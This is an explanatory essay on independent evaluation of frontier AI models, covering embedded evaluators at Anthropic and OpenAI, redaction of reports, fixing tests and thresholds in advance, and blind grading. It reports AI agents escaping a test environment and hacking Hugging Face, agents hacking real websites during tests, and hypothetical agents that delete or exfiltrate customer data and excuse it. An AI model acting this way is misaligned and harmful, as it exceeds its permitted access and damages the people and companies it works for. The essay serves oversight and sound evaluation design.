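OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a stake in a release doesn't always decide the outcome. However, OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. That summer, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another incident could have harmed OpenAI much more than a delay. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Stopping a release would be harder if a rival were about to take the company's customers or no replacement were close. Outsiders who see a developer shelve one model also can't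 see which others it should have shelved but didn't.

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator with access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In principle this combines an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence. In practice, the terms have varied a great deal:

| Assessment in 2026 | People and time | What they could examine | Limits on publication |
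|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents | Anthropic got the full report, and some METR staff got a redacted one |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site | Records of the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of scope and terms |
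| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About two and a half full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | No veto; redaction only in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

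The March pilot was small, but it found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR's public report described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix the weaknesses.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had planned on two days but agreed to two more visits so that the evaluators could resolve questions about earlier drafts. The evaluators asked for a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first provided. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

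METR's next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, was much larger. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

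Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it uses outside evaluators partly because some safety information could help criminals or competitors if published, whereas evaluators can see it and share their conclusions with the public. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR's staff get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

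### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower, giving assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily.

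The four assessors have different jobs. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. If all six members work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with three in METR's March pilot at Anthropic.

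METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for doing well on tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but the agreement limits the first phase to this run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Reviewing the tests is valuable because a developer could otherwise choose weak ones and pass them without cheating.

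Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but OpenAI's other assessors are better placed to check them independently.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish something based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that the company dropped a test after bad results, and no document records why. If OpenAI won't confirm the account, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects against rumours and misunderstandings, since employees can be wrong about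 what happened elsewhere in the company, but it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence that is least likely to exist in writing.

### What redaction does to a report

METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but said Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

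According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR said that, as a result, readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing instructions for faster AI development could do harm if that development is dangerous. But Anthropic would also gain commercially from keeping the same details secret, and it had the right to redact anything non-public, so readers can't tell whether it removed only what was unsafe to publish. A cleared third party with no stake in Anthropic, such as a government institute, could read both versions and say whether the redactions went too far.

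In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also argues that if evaluators release only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did a good job, and a developer can more easily get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, thinks that outsiders who read it carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Yet OpenAI's right to redact that report was also very broad. In both cases, how much the public learned depended largely on how the developer used its right to redact.

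Redactions don't always affect a report's conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted the omission.

Even a heavily redacted report can tell the public something new. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less certain and said it was plausible that the overall figure was higher. METR couldn't have known about this difference without access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagrees with Anthropic about whether the models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

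### Closeness and depth

Embedded evaluators find things that outsiders would miss. But after months in the same office, they may start to see the developer's problems as the developer does. They also need the developer's permission to come back.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners regulators station in the largest banks. The access is comparable, but unlike a bank, an AI developer can end the arrangement by letting the agreement expire. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that developers who arrange reviews case by case may prefer to do so when they expect good results.

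There is little direct evidence on how closeness affects judgment. Closer acquaintance made no significant difference in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, but the agents had only a few minutes to get to know anyone. Boeing's representatives had spent whole careers at the company, but they also depended on it for pay, so their case is a poor test of the effect of friendship alone.

METR's record offers some reassurance that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic still gave METR much more access later that year. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence, so the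 episode doesn't show what would happen after a verdict that delayed a release.

Evaluators could rotate staff to reduce the bias that comes from working closely with a developer, though each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. They could also agree not to take a job at the developer for a period after evaluating it. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they have examined. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods.

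Perhaps the best protection is to have embedded staff collect the evidence and colleagues who have never worked at the developer review the verdict. But those colleagues need to see the evidence. After the March pilot, only some of METR's own staff could read the report, and only in redacted form. An agreement should therefore name at least one reviewer outside the developer who can see everything.

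### Two sets of minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum and the GovAI paper both propose conditions for embedded evaluation. Besides rules on conflicts of interest and payment, both give evaluators editorial control. They differ more on what happens after an evaluator finds a problem:

| | AI Evaluator Forum | GovAI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like that of senior staff doing comparable risk assessments, except for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data | Like that of staff doing similar work; the developer must give a specific reason for refusing a request |
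| Evaluators | Several organisations, free to say where they disagree | Several where the work requires it |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | Narrowly defined, and never just because a finding is unfavourable; evaluators say whether it affects their conclusions |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, with no fixed schedule | Detailed reports at least every quarter, and a published response from the developer |
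| Raising concerns | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government in the most serious cases |
| Protection | Against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Against legal action for agreed testing and reporting; existing whistleblower rights stay in force |

The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions are stronger on independence. An evaluator who can contact the board directly doesn't have to go through an employee who may own a lot of shares, and secure funding makes it easier to publish bad news. The GovAI paper is better on follow-up, because a developer that must publish a response every quarter can't quietly ignore a recommendation.

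Neither set of conditions would necessarily have prevented Anthropic's redactions in November. Information that could help competitors move faster is arguably intellectual property, which the Forum allows developers to protect, and Anthropic didn't claim to be removing findings because they were unfavourable. Both sets would be stronger if someone other than the developer settled disputes about what counts as sensitive.

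Both also leave the power to stop a release with the developer. An evaluator can warn the board and the public, but the developer can still release the model if it is willing to accept the embarrassment. Giving outside evaluators a permanent veto would create a different problem. Some have convictions or funding that favour finding danger, and one mistaken verdict could block a safe model indefinitely.

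A temporary hold would be a reasonable compromise. For the coding agent, the product lead could propose a release date, but evaluators who don't report to the lead would choose the tests and sign the verdict. If they counted 21 or more failures, the release would stop for two weeks. During that time, the lead could challenge individual grades and the evaluators could check those objections. After that, only the board could approve a release against the verdict, and it would have to publish its reasons with the failure count.

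## Fixing tests, thresholds and re-checking rules in advance

The temporary hold on the coding agent begins at 21 counted failures. This threshold gives little protection if the team can change what counts as a failure after seeing the results. Suppose a neutral grader finds 36 failures in the 2,000 transcripts, or 1.8%, so the model fails. Any one of the changes below, made after the grading, would turn that result into a pass. The rubric is the written grading instructions.

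| Choice to fix in advance | Later change | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Drop 400 transcripts from a scenario that now looks contrived, along with 22 failures | 14 of 1,600 (0.9%) |
| How hard to push the model | Drop 1,000 runs in which the agent had extra tools, along with 27 failures | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Grading rubric | Excuse damage that the company could restore from a backup | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
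| AI grader's version and prompt | Switch to a newer grader that flags less | 18 of 2,000 (0.9%) |
| Threshold | Raise the limit from 1% to 2% | 36 of 2,000 (1.8%) |
| When to stop | Add 2,000 routine transcripts containing 2 failures | 38 of 4,000 (0.95%) |
| How to re-check anomalies | Re-read only the 36 and attribute 16 to bugs | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |

A team could give a respectable reason for each of the seven changes, and it needs only one. If a team that hopes for a pass has an independent 20% chance of finding each change convincing, it has a 79% chance of finding at least one convincing (1 − 0.8⁷). An evaluator who wants the model to fail is equally free to choose changes that favor a fail.

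The remedy is to make all seven choices before anyone knows which verdict they will favour. The plan should be precise enough that two people who disagree about the model would apply it in the same way. For example, "deletes, changes or sends out data without permission, whether or not a backup exists" is much better than "serious damage", which is too loose. The plan could define the effort spent on pushing the model by giving the hours per red-teamer, the tools and the number of attempts at each task. If the team may extend the test, the plan should specify when, and require the same mix of scenarios as before.

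The evaluation lead can then give a dated copy to someone outside the team. A developer that needs to keep its tests secret could publish a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered the text. Somebody still has to compare the final report with the plan.

A team that fixes its tests in advance can still choose easy ones. People who saw an earlier version of the agent fail in a scenario with old passwords can guess that they should leave it out. Someone with no stake in the result should approve the plan, and the people who built the model shouldn't see the test tasks.

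### Freezing the AI grader

An AI grader can change without the team's knowledge or consent, because the model's provider may update it under the same name. The plan should therefore record the grader's exact model version, prompt and settings, and how to combine its grades if it scores each transcript more than once.

Before that, the team can revise the grader as often as it likes on old transcripts. UK AISI revised its cheating grader several times to reduce false alarms, which is sensible during development. Revising the grader is riskier once the deciding results are in. Suppose the team reads the 36 flagged transcripts and adds a line to the prompt telling the grader to excuse an agent that believed it was working on a copy. The new line may sound fair, but the team wrote it after reading only transcripts that counted against the model.

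If the provider withdraws the grader or the team finds a serious defect in it, the team should run the replacement on all 2,000 transcripts and report both counts. Freezing a grader makes it consistent but not necessarily accurate, and one that misses half of the failures will go on missing them.

### The equal re-checking rule

A team that looks for bugs only in flagged transcripts can lower the failure count but never raise it. A rule requiring the team to re-examine the same share of clean transcripts as flagged ones corrects this imbalance.

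In the earlier example, an interested grader flagged 28 of the 40 real failures and left 12 among the 1,972 transcripts marked acceptable. The reviewers then wrongly attributed 40% of the flagged failures to bugs. Suppose that the same reviewers, when they re-read clean transcripts, recognise half of the failures that the grader missed:

| Re-check | Flagged re-read | Clean re-read | Failures dismissed | Failures recovered | Final count | Verdict |
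|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged, no clean | 28 | 0 | 11.2 | 0 | about 17 | passes |
| All of both | 28 | 1,972 | 11.2 | 6 | about 23 | fails |
| 25% of both | 7 | 493 | 2.8 | 1.5 | about 27 | fails |

The rule changes the verdict here, but it doesn't remove reviewers' bias. The re-check changes the count by *s*(*Mr* − *Fd*), where *s* is the share re-examined, *M* the number of missed failures, *r* the share of missed failures that reviewers recognise, *F* the number of flagged failures and *d* the share of flagged failures that they wrongly dismiss. With these numbers, reviewers would have to recognise 93% of the missed failures to keep the count at 28. If they re-read everything and recovered only 3 of the 12 missed failures, the count would fall to about 20 and the model would pass.

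The rule probably does more good by making re-checks time-consuming. At ten minutes per transcript, re-reading all 1,972 clean transcripts would take about 330 hours, and re-reading a quarter of them would take about 82. A team that has time for only a quarter would lose about three of its 28 failures on average, even if its reviewers found no missed failures among the clean transcripts.

The reviewers should draw both samples at random and, where possible, should not know which transcripts the grader flagged. If they find a genuine bug, the team should correct or repeat every run it could have affected, whatever the run's grade. For example, if the dummy database sometimes rejected valid passwords, some agents may have tried to break in and failed, leaving transcripts that look clean.

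Test results that look clean can hide serious problems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a set of Anthropic tests in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old runs. A routine re-check of a random sample would very likely have revealed the open internet connection much sooner, though it could easily have missed the three hacks among so many runs.

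### Evidence from psychology and heart trials

Scientists face a similar temptation, since journals have tended to prefer studies whose results support the hypothesis. In a *registered report*, the journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

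Researchers chose which format to use, and those who choose registered reports may be more careful, or may use them to test ideas they already doubt. The format also changes two things at once, by fixing the analysis in advance and removing the journal's reason to reject a disappointing result. Scheel and colleagues think either or both could plausibly explain part of the gap. For an AI developer, the second change would mean promising to publish the safety report whatever the verdict.

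Evidence from medicine comes from a rule change that applied to everyone. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Before publication, investigators had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones on a public US register that required them to declare their main outcome.

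Another of their findings suggests how the declaration may have mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%. The exact figure depends on whether the 12 included the two trials that had already succeeded.

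This comparison wasn't randomised either, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. Industry sponsorship doesn't either, since you'd expect it to favour positive results. But approvals of new heart drugs began to fall in about 1998, so investigators may have had weaker treatments to test. Some investigators may also have registered their trial when it was well under way, since 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000.

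The two studies are fairly good evidence that people report favorable results less often when they have to commit to their choices in advance. They don't show how many more failures AI evaluators would report if they did the same. The effect could be smaller if evaluators already fix most of their choices informally, or larger if their rubrics leave more room for judgment than a count of heart attacks does.

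### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Roughly, progress must be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be the cause. The company describes this as a potential early warning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to have several safeguards ready by the time its models reach the threshold, including full logs of its AI development and AI systems that check those logs for trouble. Judging whether a model has reached the threshold therefore affects how soon that work is due.

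In its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said it was less confident in this assessment than before. According to Brinsa, the less certain private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

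METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its published review, METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

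The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Suppose an index of AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7, a speed-up of 1.97 times. If someone re-estimates the old pace at 9.8 points, the speed-up becomes 2.01 and the verdict changes.

METR's larger assessment in October involved several choices of this kind. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of baseline also matters, because a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger.

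Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold can also depend on how one reads "attributable". METR's subjective estimate for October was that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8, which is below 2. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the July version of the policy as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, and that AI automation be a plausible explanation. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

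The word "expect" also matters. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

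Anthropic had also recently revised its threshold for automated AI research, a change its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the policy updates since the previous report. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in the report. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is more specific and acceptable, though harder to parse. Even a good revision makes it harder for outsiders to judge a verdict that comes soon afterwards, unless the developer also gives the verdict under the old wording.

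We can't tell from this history why Anthropic chose its words in August. A careful team with no stake could describe a central estimate just below 2 as "not yet by a factor of 2", but a team that hoped to stay below the threshold could also write that, sincerely believe it and defend it with the same figures. Anthropic could have left much less room for a stake to influence the judgment by specifying the index, the baseline dates, the models to include and how to treat AI's share before calculating anything.

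It could also have decided what to do when the plausible range includes 2. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as met. That would cause more false alarms, which seem acceptable when the response is better logging and security but would be harder to justify if the response were to halt development.

### Staff surveys as evidence

Anthropic used a staff survey to conclude that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, according to the model's system card. Anthropic had few better options, because the model was already too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the company relied mainly on answers from 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements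 to the tools around it.

Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. The company said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

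This re-check was one-sided because Anthropic asked all five people with worrying answers to clarify them but, as far as METR's account shows, none of the eleven with reassuring answers. Some of the eleven may have misread the question too, or become more worried on reflection. Under the equal re-checking rule, Anthropic would have contacted all 16.

The survey had other faults that a neutral reader could have caught before anyone answered it. The lowest answer was a probability below 50%, so even if everyone chose it, there could still have been a 49% chance that the model met the threshold. Staff read in the opening lines that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "less than 1%". It agreed that the risk was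 very low, but based that view on other evidence.

Better wording may not be enough, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR doubted that staff could give well-calibrated answers, based on its earlier experiments with software developers. The threshold also concerns the pace of overall progress, not the speed of employees' own work. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right. Cotra estimates that researchers might need to work about 10 times faster to double the pace of overall progress, because they still have to wait for computing power and the easier discoveries run out.

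A vague threshold would let an evaluator pick whichever of these numbers suited them. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier wording, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. A 12-fold speed-up would easily have passed the threshold under that reading. In April 2026, the company clarified that it meant the pace of progress itself.

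### Leaving room to explore

Red-teamers can reasonably object that a fixed plan would stop them from doing their job, because they find failures by following up on surprises, which nobody can list in advance. Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because developers may train models on similar tasks and the models may learn to recognise the tests.

The team can manage both problems by keeping exploration separate from the tests that decide the release. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that the coding agent copies customer data to an outside server whenever a task mentions a backup, which none of the planned tests cover. The team shouldn't add those transcripts to the 2,000, because a deliberate search for failures shows little about how common they are. It should write a second test for this behaviour, set its threshold and then run it on fresh tasks before the release decision. The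 plan can also name a few failures so serious that a single confirmed case stops the release, however someone finds it.

A plan only has to last for one release. The team can write new tests for each model, or set the procedure for generating tasks in advance and draw the tasks at random once the model is finished. This keeps the tasks fresh without letting anyone choose them based on the results.

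Some changes will still be necessary partway through. The team should log each one with its date and reason, the old and new wording, who asked for it and whether that person had seen any results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does part of this for the company's safety goals. For example, it keeps the original text of an internal red-teaming goal that Anthropic set on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. According to the entry, Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. The entry also describes the work that met the goal.

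Mowshowitz accepts that a developer may sometimes have good evidence for a more lenient rule. But he argues that it should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, and should need a much better reason to change a rule while a decision is pending. For the coding agent, the team could enforce this by reporting the verdict under both the old and the new rule. If the board raised the limit to 2% after seeing 36 failures, the team would have to report that the model failed under the 1% rule and passed only under one the board adopted afterwards.

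## Grading without knowing which model is being judged

Even with a rubric fixed in advance, some transcripts are ambiguous, and a grader who wants a pass can read them generously. Asking this grader to be fair may not help much, because honest people who reason their way to the verdict they want already believe they are being fair. In *blind grading*, the grader doesn't know which model produced the transcript or which verdict is wanted. A blind grader may own as many shares and want the release just as much, but can't tell which verdict would help.

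The coding agent that deleted customer records wrote that the database was probably a staged copy. A grader who knows that the agent is their employer's has a reason to accept this excuse. If, as far as the grader knows, the transcript is just as likely to come from a rival's model, accepting the excuse could equally help the rival, so the grader has little reason to accept or reject it except its merits.

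Blinding also keeps prior beliefs out of the grades, because staff who are optimistic about their company's models can't grade them more generously if they don't know which models are theirs.

### What unblinded doctors miss

Much of the best evidence on blinding comes from clinical trials, where an assessor often has to judge whether a treatment failed, for example by checking whether a wound has healed. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients in total, that used two sets of assessors for the same outcome. One set knew which treatment each patient had received and the other didn't.

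The unblinded assessors, who knew which treatment each patient got, found 984 failures, 26% fewer than the 1,335 the blinded assessors found. Hope for the new treatment can't explain the whole gap, because the unblinded assessors also found 18% fewer failures in the control groups. But they found 35% fewer among patients who got the new treatment, which is about a fifth fewer after adjusting for the gap in the control groups. A bias of that size would reduce the 36 failures found by the coding agent's neutral grader to about 28, the number the invented interested grader found.

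The researchers expressed each trial's result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors arrived at 0.80, for instance, unblinded ones would arrive at about 0.51, and the treatment would look far better than it was.

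In the trials with data on agreement, the two sets of assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, but reclassifying about 3% of the patients in a typical trial would have removed the bias. Similarly, 20 wrong grades out of 2,000 were enough to pass the coding agent. High agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that a grader's stake hasn't changed the verdict.

The results varied a lot, and in 6 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. In every trial, the two sets of assessors may also have differed in other ways, such as their profession or when they saw the patients. The bias wasn't clearly larger among assessors who were more involved in running the trial. You'd expect it to be if a personal stake were the main cause, so much of the bias may have come simply from what the assessors expected to see.

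### Why a larger study found no difference

Eight years later, Hróbjartsson was part of a team that got a very different result. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which reports the MetaBLIND study, compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. Of the 1,153 trials, 397 bore on whether blinding assessors matters when the outcome calls for judgment. On average, odds ratios in unblinded trials were 1.01 times those in blinded trials, so leaving out blinding did not appear to exaggerate the effects. The more subjective outcomes showed no clear effect either. The researchers wrote that they had not expected this.

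Both results can be right, because the two studies made different comparisons. The 2012 review compared two judgments of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may differ in more than their blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for example, that trials with looser rules about who can join and how closely patients follow the treatment may be less likely to use blinding. Such trials would also tend to find smaller benefits. If looser rules shrank the measured benefit by about as much as unblinded assessors exaggerated it, the comparison would show no difference between blinded and unblinded trials.

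Some of the trials that MetaBLIND counted as blinded may also have lost their blinding, which would hide part of any effect. But few trials use two sets of assessors, and the researchers who do use them may have the most reason to worry about bias. The 2012 result could therefore overstate the problem in ordinary trials.

The studies' results are also closer than their averages suggest. MetaBLIND's plausible range ran from 0.86 to 1.18, so a true average between 0.86 and 0.96 would fit both. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled the available research and got an average of 0.86 from comparisons within the same trials and 0.82 from comparisons between trials. They had moderate confidence in the first figure and low confidence in the second. The best reading seems to be that bias is modest on average but much larger in some settings.

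In some settings, knowing what is being judged may introduce almost no bias. In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined cancer trials judged by both local doctors and a central team of reviewers. The doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. Compared with the reviewers' assessments, theirs made the drugs look about 5% better at delaying the cancer's growth, and no better at shrinking tumours. Cancer researchers have detailed published criteria for measuring tumours, which may limit how much a doctor's hopes can affect the result. But only a little over half of the trials that used both kinds of assessor reported both results, so larger gaps may have gone unpublished.

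Safety evaluators look for harms rather than benefits, and the evidence for blinding assessors of harms is weaker still. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no difference in harm estimates between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors (a ratio of 1.00, from 858 trials). But trials found less harm when patients or their carers knew who was getting the drug (a ratio of 0.68, from only about 80 trials). This suggests that bias can enter before any assessor sees the record.

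Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever feasible. It is usually more feasible with transcripts than with patients, because patients can tell the grader which treatment they received.

### Fingerprints and the order of information

Forensic scientists have shown that a fact about the case can change an expert's judgment even when the expert has nothing to gain. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) showed each of five experts a pair of fingerprints that the same expert had declared a match in real casework. They suggested that it was the pair from a notorious FBI error, which had linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to the British Psychological Society, only one expert called the pair a match this time, three said that the prints didn't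 match, and one couldn't decide.

Five people is a tiny sample, and few examiners hear anything so dramatic about a case. A follow-up described in slides from the National Academies used six experienced examiners and more ordinary context. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

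Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, gave 17 DNA analysts the evidence from a real gang rape case without telling them anything about the case. Most reached a different conclusion from the laboratory that had known the details. Those details may have swayed the laboratory, but the 17 analysts also disagreed with one another, so ordinary differences in judgment could explain some of the disagreement.

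Examiners need some context, since somebody has to compare the print from the crime scene with the suspect's. *Linear sequential unmasking* controls the order in which they see it. The examiner studies the crime scene print alone and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Any later changes to the first analysis are limited and documented. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory moved towards this approach partly because investigators blamed circular reasoning for the Mayfield error. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

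Critics of blinding object that context makes experts more accurate. A confession is evidence of guilt, and a developer's good record is some evidence that its next model is safe. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* credits Bill Thompson with one reply, that irrelevant details can make an examiner settle for weaker evidence of a match, which can sharply raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The developer's record also influences the decision twice if graders use it to settle ambiguous transcripts and executives then cite it again when they weigh the failure count. It is better to let the executives consider it once, in the open.

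### Blind analysis in physics

In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman defines a blind analysis as "a measurement which is performed without looking at the answer". An early example is Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle in the apparatus, which Dunnington didn't measure accurately until the rest of the analysis was ready to publish.

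Physicists now often do this with software that adds a fixed, secret number to the result. The team checks its work, fixes bugs and settles disputes using the shifted value. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), researchers remove the offset only just before publication, and for a fully blind analysis they must agree beforehand to accept the result, whatever it is. This is a good remedy for one-sided bug-hunting, in which a team stops looking for errors once a correction moves the result towards the answer it hoped for. With the true result hidden, the team can't tell when that has happened.

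Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had made several corrections to its data and chosen which experimental runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis. The group published no further results on free quarks, according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016).

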